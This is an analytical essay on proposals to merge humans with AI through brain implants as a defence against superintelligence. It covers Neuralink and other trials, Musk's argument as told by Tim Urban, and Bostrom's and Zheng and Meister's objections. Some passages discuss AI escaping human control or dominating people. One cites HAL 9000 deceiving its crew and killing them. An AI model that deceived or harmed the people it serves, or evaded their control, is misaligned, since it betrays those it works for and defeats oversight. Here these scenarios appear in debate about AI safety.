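# Merging humans with AI through brain-computer interfaces as a safety strategy

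## Brain implants from Kevin Warwick's experiments to the trials of 2026

Supporters of merging humans with AI through brain-computer interfaces, especially Elon Musk, propose it as a way to protect people from machines much more intelligent than they are. They argue that people whose brains are connected to AI by implants could keep pace with it, and that AI connected to people would be safer for them.

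Merging humans with AI is proposed as a response to the risk of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The usual response is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend it to have. Merging changes the people instead. Whether it could work depends partly on what implants can do, which researchers have been testing for almost thirty years.

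### Reading, writing and repair

A brain-computer interface links nerve cells to a computer by recording their activity or stimulating them. Some interfaces sit on the scalp, but these can distinguish only a few commands. The more capable ones are implants, which surgeons place inside the body, close to the cells.

An implant records, or reads, the brief change in voltage that a nerve cell produces when it fires. An electrode next to the cell picks up the change, a chip turns it into numbers, and a program called a decoder searches the numbers for patterns that go with what the person is trying to do, such as moving a hand to the left. The decoder learns those patterns from the person, usually while he or she attempts a series of known movements. A few hundred well-separated cells are enough for typing, decoding speech or moving an artificial limb, according to the engineering review *Bidirectional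 Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

In stimulation, or writing, the electrode instead passes a small current that makes nearby cells fire. The main success of this approach is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them directly to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged cells of the inner ear. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than a million people have benefited from one. The cochlear implant is the best-understood kind of writing, but after decades of work the hearing it provides is usable but coarse. Users still struggle with music and with conversation in a noisy room because the implant has few electrodes and their currents spread into one another.

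Cochlear implants restore a lost function. Augmentation raises a healthy person's abilities above the normal human range, and merging with AI would be a very ambitious form of it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish restoration from sensing what no human can sense, such as infrared light or magnetic fields, and from enhancing thought and memory. They classify a device that might serve several of these ends first by the use and users its makers intended. This rule is sensible because the same electrodes could in principle restore or enhance, and it is easy to move from discussing an implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor to discussing one that improves the mind.

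### Warwick's chip and Warwick's nerve

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, tested augmentation on himself. In August 1998 a doctor put a small radio transponder under the skin of his forearm, where it stayed for nine days. The transponder sent an identifying signal that computers in his department used to open doors and switch on lights as he came near. It did not connect to his nerves. A card in his pocket could have done the same, so the experiment showed little more than that a person could carry and use such a chip inside the body.

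The second experiment involved a real interface with the nervous system. From 14 March to 18 June 2002, Warwick had an array of electrodes in the median nerve of his left arm, one of the main nerves of the hand. The array had 100 electrodes, according to Warwick (2007), and could both record signals from the nerve and stimulate it. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports the results.

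The main test used an artificial hand with sensors for force and slip. The array stimulated Warwick's nerve according to the sensors' readings, so he could feel what the hand was doing while blindfolded. He then used his own nerve signals to close the hand on an object with suitable force. He also controlled the hand in Reading over the internet from New York, and steered an electric wheelchair. His response to the stimulation improved considerably over the three months, which the team took as a sign that he had learned to process the incoming signals. The team found no infection, and Warwick noticed no loss of feeling or movement. They removed the array because the connection through his skin was wearing out.

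Warwick also used the array in two stranger experiments. In one, ultrasonic sensors sent pulses to his nerve that came faster as an object got closer, and he could judge distances with his eyes covered. In the other, his wife Irena had electrodes placed in a nerve in her arm, and he felt a pulse when she closed her hand. Warwick and his co-workers published that exchange in 2004 as a first step in "thought communication", which rather overstates the result, since the pulse conveyed only a hand movement. Still, the signal had gone from one nervous system to another without sight, hearing or speech.

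Some specialists were unimpressed. A week after the implant went in, New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) quoted a critic who thought it good for the entertainment industry but "not going to contribute anything to neuroscience". That was harsh, and premature without any results. The experiment went on to show that a healthy man could learn to use touch signals from a hand across the room, a modest finding given that the only subject was also the lead investigator.

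The larger reservation is that the array sat in a nerve in Warwick's arm, not in his brain, a choice he attributed partly to safety. A nerve in the arm carries commands that the brain has already formed for the hand. Warwick steered the wheelchair by opening and closing his hand, which he could have used to push a joystick instead. The ultrasonic sense does count as augmentation, since humans don't naturally have it. But neither experiment affected memory, reasoning or speed of thought, the abilities that a contest with superintelligence would require.

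Warwick himself had such a contest in mind. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and then dominate them. In *I, Cyborg* (2002), his book about the implants, he argued that people should avoid this by upgrading themselves with the technology, and that those who chose to stay merely human would become something like a subspecies. His argument rests on two claims, that greater intelligence brings control and that an implant can give people greater intelligence. The experiments bear only on the second claim and support it only weakly. They showed that a healthy person can tolerate an array in a nerve for three months and learn to use it.

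### From the arm to the motor cortex

Researchers put electrodes into the brain for medical reasons, not to enhance people. *Feasibility Study of a Neural Interface System for Quadriplegic Patients* describes early work on a system called BrainGate. The researchers first implanted arrays in six macaque monkeys. The human part of the study enrolled five quadriplegic patients and used an array on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A simple decoder used linear regression to match brain signals to intended actions, and the researchers tested whether patients could move a cursor to targets on a screen.

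Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 for reasons much like Warwick's. Its first published design, tested in rats, had 96 flexible threads carrying up to 3,072 electrodes, and a surgical robot that could insert six threads a minute. Pisarchik, Maksimenko and Hramov (2019), in *From Novel Technology to Novel Applications*, welcomed the design as a possible prototype for clinical use, but noticed that Neuralink gave no results for stimulation, even though it wrote that its electronics could stimulate through every channel. This omission matters because merging requires signals to travel both to and from the brain. Neuralink's best-known work with patients since then has also focused on reading brain signals.

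Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident in 2016 had paralysed from the neck down. Before the implant he worked a computer with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024, at a hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and the company's robot sewed fine threads, laced with electrodes, into his motor cortex. The device is about the size of a quarter and sends out its data by radio. When Arbaugh thinks of where the cursor should go, the threads pick up his intention to move and software turns it into cursor movements. This lets him browse the web, send messages and play chess. He can also open a chat window with an AI, just as he could if he were able to use a mouse. *The Merge*, a long profile of him by the journalist Ashlee Vance, describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain", but it is hard to see what in the device would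 justify that.

A brain implant's interface capacity is the amount of raw neural data that its electrodes and data link can handle. In Neuralink's N1 implant, the electrodes collect far more data than the radio link can carry. The implant has 1,024 channels. If each takes 20,000 samples a second at 10 bits a sample, the total is about 200 million bits a second, the figure Sen and colleagues give. The radio link can carry about 1 million bits a second.

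Heat sets that limit. Brain tissue should not warm by more than about 1 °C, which limits the whole implant to some 70 milliwatts and leaves about 10 milliwatts for the radio. A conventional low-energy link uses around 10 nanojoules per bit, so 10 milliwatts can send about 1 million bits a second. Sending the full signal at that rate of energy use would take 2 watts, nearly thirty times the limit for the entire implant. The chip therefore has to discard most of the signal before transmission. Neuralink set a public challenge to compress the data two-hundredfold without loss, but later analysis put the theoretical limit below tenfold, because so much of the recording is electrical noise that no method can compress. More efficient radio links exist in the laboratory, and Sen and colleagues expect them to ease the problem.

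Unlike these numbers, the information rate measures how much a person communicates. It is the number of bits per second that someone takes in or expresses while doing a task, and it is far lower. Arbaugh's chess moves, for example, require far less than a million bits a second.

### Speech, and a line to Grok

The fastest progress has been in speech. A speech implant records brain activity as a person tries to say words, and a decoder turns it into text or a synthetic voice. In September 2026 Neuralink released footage of a participant in its speech trial, VOICE, telling his partner that he loved her. According to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it, and software spoke it in a voice modelled on his former voice.

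On 28 October, Neuralink reported that one participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got 5.8% of words wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家 pointed out in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that these numbers come from a company post and a conference talk, and that there is no full paper. Neuralink had not explained what the test consisted of or how stable the performance was. The trial is due to enrol about six people. Its primary measure is harm from the device or the surgery within twelve months, and speech performance is a secondary measure.

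University groups had reached similar speeds earlier. The Chinese blogger 老孙去也 (2026) compares the results in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size, though 23.8% of the words were wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78 words a minute. The electrodes, vocabularies and tests differed, so a ranking would mean little. Neuralink's error rate comes from a single participant's first week. If it holds up over months and in free conversation, it will be a large improvement on the Stanford figure.

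The strongest evidence on daily use comes from a University of California, Davis study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The participant, a man with ALS, used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, about six and a half hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. (*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) gives the period as over two years.) When he read out set sentences, the system got 99.2% of words right. He kept a full-time job. Family members learned to connect and start the device, so no researcher had to be in the house, which may well matter more to a patient than communicating ten words a minute faster.

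Paradromics (2026), one of Neuralink's commercial rivals, announced in September that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used its fully implanted device to answer open questions and talk with her grandchildren by phone, in words she chose herself. This too is a company's account of its first participant.

In the autumn, a Neuralink participant gave commands to Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, by imagining speech. This was the nearest thing yet to the merging that Musk describes. Euronews, in *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026), described it as connecting a human brain to Grok. The decoded commands served the same purpose as typed prompts. That is very valuable for someone who can neither type nor speak, but sending a model commands this way does not make it part of the sender's mind.

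### Who has received an implant

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the start of LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial in the United States of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage test whose results can support an application to sell a device. The approval covers only the trial, and the implant remains experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company says more than 30 people have taken part in its studies so far, which *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (Faisal, 2026) places in the United States, Canada and Britain. LINK will enrol adults severely paralysed by ALS and test whether they can move a cursor, type and run assistive devices by thought. Neuralink has not disclosed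 how many people it will recruit.

All of these trials are for people who have lost movement or speech. No healthy person is publicly known to have received a brain implant for augmentation. The closest case is Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist and pioneer of speech implants, who paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his healthy brain in 2014. He wanted recordings of normal speech for his research, not new abilities, and he could not talk for a time after the operation. Warwick was also healthy, and his array did give him a new sense, but it was in his arm rather than his brain.

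## Elon Musk's case for merging and Tim Urban's account of it

Musk founded Neuralink with the general public in mind, although its patients are people who cannot move or speak. The fullest account of his reasons is *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an essay of about 38,000 words that the American blogger Tim Urban published on Wait But Why in April 2017.

Urban had unusual access. He met half of Neuralink's founding team in San Francisco, talked to the others over the next few weeks, and questioned Musk at length about the far future. The blog The Question Concerning Technology (2017) reports that Musk had earlier invited Urban to write about Tesla and SpaceX, and that this essay also had Musk's blessing. It calls Urban's thoughts on technology "ill-informed, glib, and almost entirely lacking in critical judgment". That is too harsh, since Urban puts one serious objection to Musk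 and prints his rather weak answer. Still, the essay is much better evidence of what Musk believed than of whether he was right.

### The argument

Part 6 of the essay contains the case for merging. It comes down to six claims:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody will stop its development.
2. The main dangers are that a few people monopolise AI, or that AI escapes human control.
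3. How closely a person can be joined to an AI depends on how fast the two communicate, and the slow part is what the person sends out.
4. An AI that stays separate from people is more likely to turn on them than one that works as part of their minds.
5. If billions of people each had such an AI, they would check one another, and AI would express the will of humanity as a whole.
6. The interface must therefore arrive before superintelligence gets far ahead.

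Before Musk came to treat superintelligence as inevitable, he told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build it. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop it well. He pointed to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one and about a year later was beating every top player it met. He expected AI to move on to games with more "degrees of freedom", meaning more ways for things to go, and eventually to reality, which has the most.

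Urban thinks nobody will stop building AI because of the "Human Colossus", his name for humanity's pooled knowledge and effort, which he pictures as a single giant organism. Nobody steers it; economic competition drives it to build whatever creates value, and a machine that can think would create a great deal. Urban thinks pleading with the Colossus is useless, but a profitable new industry can redirect it, as he thought Tesla was doing with electric cars. Neuralink would do the same for brain interfaces, supporting itself by selling medical devices until it made a breakthrough big enough to draw everyone else into the field.

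The fear of monopoly is that whoever had the only superintelligence could prevent anyone else from building one. The fear of losing control applies even if the AI isn't hostile. Urban compares the danger to the way people treat animals, which they mostly harm while doing something else. Musk told him that people might end up like house cats, and that this would be a good outcome.

Musk thinks phones and laptops have already made people cyborgs, but that the connection is too slow, especially from person to device. He noted that people used to type with ten fingers and now use two thumbs. He also regards language as lossy compression, because part of a thought is lost when a speaker puts it into words and a listener interprets them. He told Urban that if the link is too slow, the AI is "just going to go by itself".

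A fast enough link would make the AI what Musk calls a digital tertiary layer. In his simplified picture, the brain already has two layers: the limbic system, which produces emotions and drives, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. The third would consist of an interface to nearly all the brain's nerve cells and an AI in the cloud adapted to its owner. Urban explains the idea by noting that someone who needs food says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". When the AI solved a problem, its owner would likewise feel that they had solved it, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal conflict.

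The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam helped Urban divide this into stages. In the first, a person asks the cloud for a fact and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. In the second, the person knows the answer a moment later, as if remembering it. In the third, the answer comes so smoothly that the person cannot tell whether it came from the brain or the cloud. The last stage is deep understanding, such as suddenly knowing *Moby Dick* as well as someone who has read it, and Naam thought this might never come. Giving Grok commands by imagined speech does not reach even the first stage, because the answer would also have to arrive through the implant.

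Musk bases the safety claim on a comparison with the brain's two existing layers, the limbic system and the cortex. The cortex is far more intelligent, but it doesn't get rid of the limbic system. Both belong to the same person, and much of the cortex's activity goes toward satisfying limbic drives. Musk hopes a superintelligent third layer would relate to the cortex in the same way, but the comparison alone can't show that it would.

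Musk's answer to the risk of monopoly is for a great many people to merge with AI. If everyone came from the planet Krypton, he said, Superman's powers would be fine, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together. Each could use AI to defend itself against the others, and because every AI would be tied to somebody's will, AI as a whole would do roughly what a great many people wanted.

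This makes timing crucial. Musk told Urban that he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics because people take twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". He expected healthy people to be using the devices within eight to ten years. Warwick had already urged people to upgrade themselves before machines overtook them, and Musk added the idea of using the machine's own intelligence as the upgrade.

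### One plan, two companies

Urban also connects Neuralink to OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk and Sam Altman helped found as a non-profit in 2015. He borrows Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "of the people, by the people, for the people". OpenAI would provide the "by" and "for". It would publish its discoveries so that thousands of groups could build advanced AI for their own purposes, and no secretive developer would achieve it long before the rest. Urban admits that criminals and dictators could read the publications too. Neuralink would provide the "of" by making AI an extension of people.

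The OpenAI half of this plan did not last. Musk left its board in 2018, the laboratory set up a profit-making arm the following year, and it stopped publishing how its best models work. In 2023 Musk started a competitor, xAI. This matters to the argument because an implant does not by itself make AI widely available. If a handful of companies run the models, people with implants would be renting their third layer from those companies.

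### Urban's doubts and Musk's reply

Urban admits he found it hard to believe that the AI would be "me". At first he kept imagining a voice in his head or a partner to think with, and both seemed like somebody else. One night, while he was rereading Musk's remarks, the idea suddenly made sense to him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both. He compares the experience to the moments when relativity seems intuitive, and says he is somewhere between believing the idea and taking Musk's word for it. He takes Musk's word because Musk knows how to colonise Mars, which is a weak reason to trust him on a question about the self.

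His other reservation, which is harder to dismiss, was that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. When he told Musk this, Musk agreed, but said that raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude was "directionally correct" and would make things better, though it would not solve every problem. Musk asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

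The reply makes the proposal easier to defend but also much weaker, since merging now only has to improve people's chances. If the AI is safe because it is part of the person, it matters how fast the interface must be to make it so, and Musk gave no figure. An interface could be a thousand times faster than typing with thumbs and still leave the AI idle most of the time. Others were also pursuing a different approach in 2017, alignment, which would make AI safer whether or not anyone had an implant, and Musk was backing OpenAI partly for that purpose.

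### What Musk has said since

Musk had been making parts of this case in public for nearly a year before Urban's essay appeared. At the Code Conference in California in June 2016, he warned that people could become house cats to AI and suggested a digital layer above the cortex as perhaps the best solution. In Dubai in February 2017, he said that a fast brain interface might solve the problems of keeping AI under control and keeping people useful.

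Over the next few years Musk put more weight on keeping people useful. He still told the news site Axios in November 2018 that Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, so that governments and large companies would not have a monopoly on intelligence. But at Neuralink's first public presentation, in July 2019, he argued that people would be "left behind" even if AI turned out to be benign, and that an interface would give them the option of going along. That is a reason to want an implant, but it isn't a safety argument, because it doesn't depend on merging preventing a catastrophe.

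On Lex Fridman's podcast in August 2024, Musk made a different safety argument. He said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person's few words, and that faster human output would help align AI with what people collectively want. He repeated this argument to China Central Television on 23 September 2026. 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports that he said talking to a person would be, for an AI, like a person talking to a tree, and that any technology that speeds up human communication improves the alignment between people and machines. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) adds, in its own words rather than Musk's, that Neuralink's ultimate goal is symbiosis with AI. In the same interview, according to China Central Television's published transcript, Musk put the chance of a good future at 90% and the risk of people being replaced at 10%.

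In 2017 Musk wanted the person and the AI to become one. In his recent interviews they remain separate, and the interface improves communication between them. This goal is more modest and easier to believe, because people give better instructions when they can give more of them. But a faster connection would still leave the AI separate from its owner, and in 2017 Musk thought this separation was what made AI dangerous.

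A month later, talking to his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*, Musk sounded less hopeful about control of any kind. Huxiu published a Chinese version as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). According to Huxiu's summary, Musk held that people cannot expect to stay in charge of a vastly superior intelligence, which would watch them from a distance much as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He said the most important principle of alignment was the pursuit of truth, together with curiosity about the universe. He warned against training a model to accept contradictions, citing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered both to deliver its crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and decides to kill them so that it can do both. On this view, safety would have to come from the AI's own character, whether or not people have implants.

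### Altman, Johnson and Buterin

Sam Altman reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it would be better for them to form one team. This assumes that an AI would want dominance. Altman did not think the merger had to involve surgery, and suggested that people might instead become very close friends with a chatbot, which Musk would consider far too slow.

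Musk thought phones gave people superpowers but that people's connection to them was too slow, whereas Altman thought the merger had already begun because phones controlled what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He admitted that he had become addicted to the internet himself. If merging is like that, a faster connection could leave people with less control.

Altman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, it plans to use ultrasound, which can reach centimetres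 into the brain, along with proteins that would attach to nerve cells and make their activity easier to detect. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years.

Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as human-level AI itself, because it would make the technology meaningful to people. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience". As with Musk in 2019, the appeal is what people could do with AI. Neither statement claims that the device would prevent disaster, and the fear of conflict that opened Altman's case nine years ago is absent.

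Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who founded the brain-interface company Kernel in 2016, took a more hopeful position. He was less concerned with defending people against AI than with developing human intelligence alongside it. In an October 2016 TechCrunch article, he argued that screens, keyboards and voice commands limit people's ability to co-evolve with their machines. Kernel later switched from implants to helmets that measure brain activity from outside the skull.

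Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was more worried. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that if people want a superintelligent future in which they are more than pets, some form of merging looks like the most natural route. He proposed starting with AI tools that work in close exchange with a person, then moving on to brain interfaces. If people take part at every step, he reasoned, they have less reason to hand high-level planning over to the AI, and the AI has fewer chances to act on its own in ways nobody wanted. This is a better safety argument than Musk's because it doesn't depend on what the AI feels like to its owner. But it does require people to be quick enough to take part, since an AI that has to wait for a human partner will lose to one working alone.

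## Whether an implant could keep people level with AI

Buterin's version of merging needs people who can think fast enough to take part in an AI's work, and Musk's needs a link fast enough that the AI doesn't carry on without them. Three years before Urban's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that implants were unlikely to provide either. He made the argument briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and what could follow. It appears in chapter 2, where he surveys possible routes to superintelligence and judges brain-computer interfaces an unlikely one.

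### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom's first objection is that the surgery is risky. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection or bleeding, move out of place, or impair thinking. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A person with a severe disability may accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. This part of his case is the most likely to become outdated. The patients in the study had a degenerative disease and electrodes deep in the brain, and surgeons may find safer methods. Still, Neuralink's thirty or so participants are far too few to show that the operation is safe for billions of healthy people.

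Bostrom then argues that augmentation is much harder than therapy. A cochlear implant does a job that a healthy inner ear already does, so its designers know what signals the nerve normally receives. Nobody has a comparable model for a device that makes a healthy person more intelligent. He adds that most of what an implant could offer such a person is already available through the eyes and hands, at far less risk and expense. For example, people can use the internet without having to "plug a fiber optic cable into our brains".

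The retina alone sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, according to Bostrom, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. An implant that delivered more data would not make anyone think or learn much faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to make sense of it. To benefit, a person would also need to upgrade the parts of the brain that do this, which means almost the whole brain. Bostrom calls the result a "whole brain prosthesis" and points out that it would be human-level AI, which could run on a computer outside the body without any surgery.

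This is a good argument against faster input as a route to superintelligence, but Bostrom gives little attention to devices that would improve a single ability, such as memory. His answer to those has to be his earlier point that a person can get most of the benefit by looking something up on a screen.

His last point is that brains lack the common formats that let computers exchange files. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises him as saying that "downloading" from one brain to another looks infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Bostrom argues that even if a brain could learn to interpret signals an implant sent to the cortex, much as Warwick learned to use the pulses in his arm, it could learn the same patterns as a picture on the retina or a sound in the ear.

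Nearly all of this is about getting information into the brain, whereas Musk was mainly worried about getting it out. Fortune (2017) quotes him in Dubai saying that the problem was the speed of the connection, "particularly output". He gave Urban the example of a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need many words to describe even roughly. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's argument about the retina and still want an implant to send information out of the brain.

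### Ten bits per second

In the Dubai speech, Musk said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing on a phone manages about 10, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. He attributed the human limit to typing with thumbs. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), by two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, gives the same figure for people but attributes it to the speed of thinking itself.

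A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with twenty such questions. Well-chosen questions can pick out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the first player took a few seconds to think of it, they chose at 10 bits per second or less.

To measure the information rate in other tasks, Zheng and Meister use a standard formula:

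I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes variation unrelated to the task, such as whether a typist holds a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words per second. A word has about 5 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, far less than a random choice among all the keys would. The sum is therefore:

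2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on that predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The match with Musk's number is partly a coincidence. He was talking about phones, and very few people can type 120 words a minute with their thumbs. At 40 words a minute, the same calculation gives about 3 bits per second. So Musk is right that people could express more than they can type with their thumbs, but the difference is roughly threefold, and he told Urban that a neural interface should improve output by "many orders of magnitude".

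Blindfolded speedcubing is a better test than typing of whether the fingers or the mind set the limit, because it separates looking from moving. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second, while doing little with their hands. Competitors divide their time about equally between inspecting and solving, but inspection should take far less time than solving if the hands were the main bottleneck.

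To check whether memorising the cube slows solvers down, Zheng and Meister looked at contests with much longer delays and found rates in the same narrow range. One record holder studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait, which works out at about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

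Some of the other rates they collected are higher:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

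"Ten bits per second" is therefore a rough average, and the paper's title makes it sound firmer than it is. Part of the spread comes from differences in how the bits were counted. The listening figure is based on an assumed 160 words a minute at 1 bit per character, while the speech figure is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language. The reading figure is based on the assumption that the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time. Even so, the highest rate in the table is only five times the typist's, which would be a welcome improvement to a phone but is tiny compared with a trillion.

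### "The Musk illusion"

Zheng and Meister address Neuralink directly in a passage headed "The Musk illusion". Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. The two neuroscientists compare this to the feeling that the whole visual scene is sharp and colourful. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, but the scene feels sharp everywhere because they can look anywhere. Similarly, people have thoughts one at a time, but because they could have any of about a thousand in the next second, they feel as if they have them all at once.

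"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could "just use a telephone" instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who commented on an early version of the paper, told *Scientific American* ("The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking") that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit.

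Urban's own essay gives some support to this view. It includes a graph by Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist who works on brain interfaces, that compares the speeds of different parts of the nervous system with those of computers. Urban uses the graph to show how much faster people think than they communicate, but the graph puts thinking at only 30 bits per second. If that is right, an implant that captured every thought would send data about three times as fast as Musk's phone typist.

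The prediction about Musk's brain has not been confirmed. Every rate in the table comes from a task with a correct answer or an outward response, because researchers need one to score performance. The paper leaves out activities such as dreaming, for which an information rate would be hard even to define. Musk's mental image of a bouquet belongs with these activities. A defender of Neuralink can say that images and half-formed ideas pass through the mind faster than any contest reveals, and nobody has measured them well enough to rule that out. The performance of memory champions counts somewhat against this, though, because people who really held rich images in their heads should win memory contests easily.

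No one knows why the limit exists, either. A single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 cells, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. The brain seems to have more than enough circuits for many trains of thought at once, yet people pursue one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A future implant might conceivably release the unused capacity, but nobody could design one without first knowing what restricts people to one train of thought. Recording from the motor cortex, as Neuralink does, would not remove that restriction.

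### What more electrodes would buy

Implant makers have an obvious interest in showing that people need fast interfaces. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, took up the challenge in a reply to the two neuroscientists. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, considers 14 major joint groups, including the shoulders, knees and spine. If each can take 10 positions and a computer samples them 10 times a second, describing the body's posture takes:

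14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

In a shorter article, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics presents the 465 bits as almost fifty times the 10-bit figure, and argues that people limited to 10 bits per second couldn't manage everyday movements. The comparison doesn't work because the 465 bits count every posture the joints could adopt as though a person chose each one separately. Someone who decides to pick up a cup makes one choice, and practised routines in the brain and spinal cord arrange the elbow and wrist.

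Angle's own essay is more careful and concedes most of what matters to this question. Because he sells implants, his concession is stronger evidence than the 465 figure. He invites the reader to try writing a different sentence with each hand while speaking. The body can make all the movements, but the mind can't direct them. He concludes that the figures seem to undermine the hope of transcending human limits through brain interfaces, since that hope assumes people's input and output are holding them back. He jokes that an implant with access to every thought could send whatever its owner wanted to do over a 1959 modem running at 100 bits per second.

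Angle gives other reasons for adding electrodes. An implant may have to record an enormous amount of neural data to work out one word reliably, just as a traffic camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate that takes only a few bits to send. Neuralink's N1 collects about 200 million bits per second, while a person using its speech implant at 75 words a minute expresses about 6 bits per second, by the calculation used earlier for a typist. Angle also argues that paralysed people want to feel themselves moving a limb, not just have a robot finish the job. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that a healthy person with one would think faster.

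In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains where the extra data goes. He separates three things that people often treat as one when they talk about "bandwidth": the capacity of the interface, the set of brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what the person recognises and confirms as his or her own expression. Each can grow without the next growing at the same rate.

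When someone using a speech decoder is choosing a word, for example, the brain may activate several candidates, and the person may prepare to say one and then decide against it. With more electrodes the decoder can detect more of these candidates, but the user still has to choose one, or the decoder could say things they never meant to say. The man in Neuralink's VOICE trial had to confirm "I love you" before the software spoke it. Prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, much as a phone suggests the next word, so Jiang expects real gains at first. After that, the pace depends increasingly on how quickly people form and approve their intentions, which extra electrodes don't speed up much.

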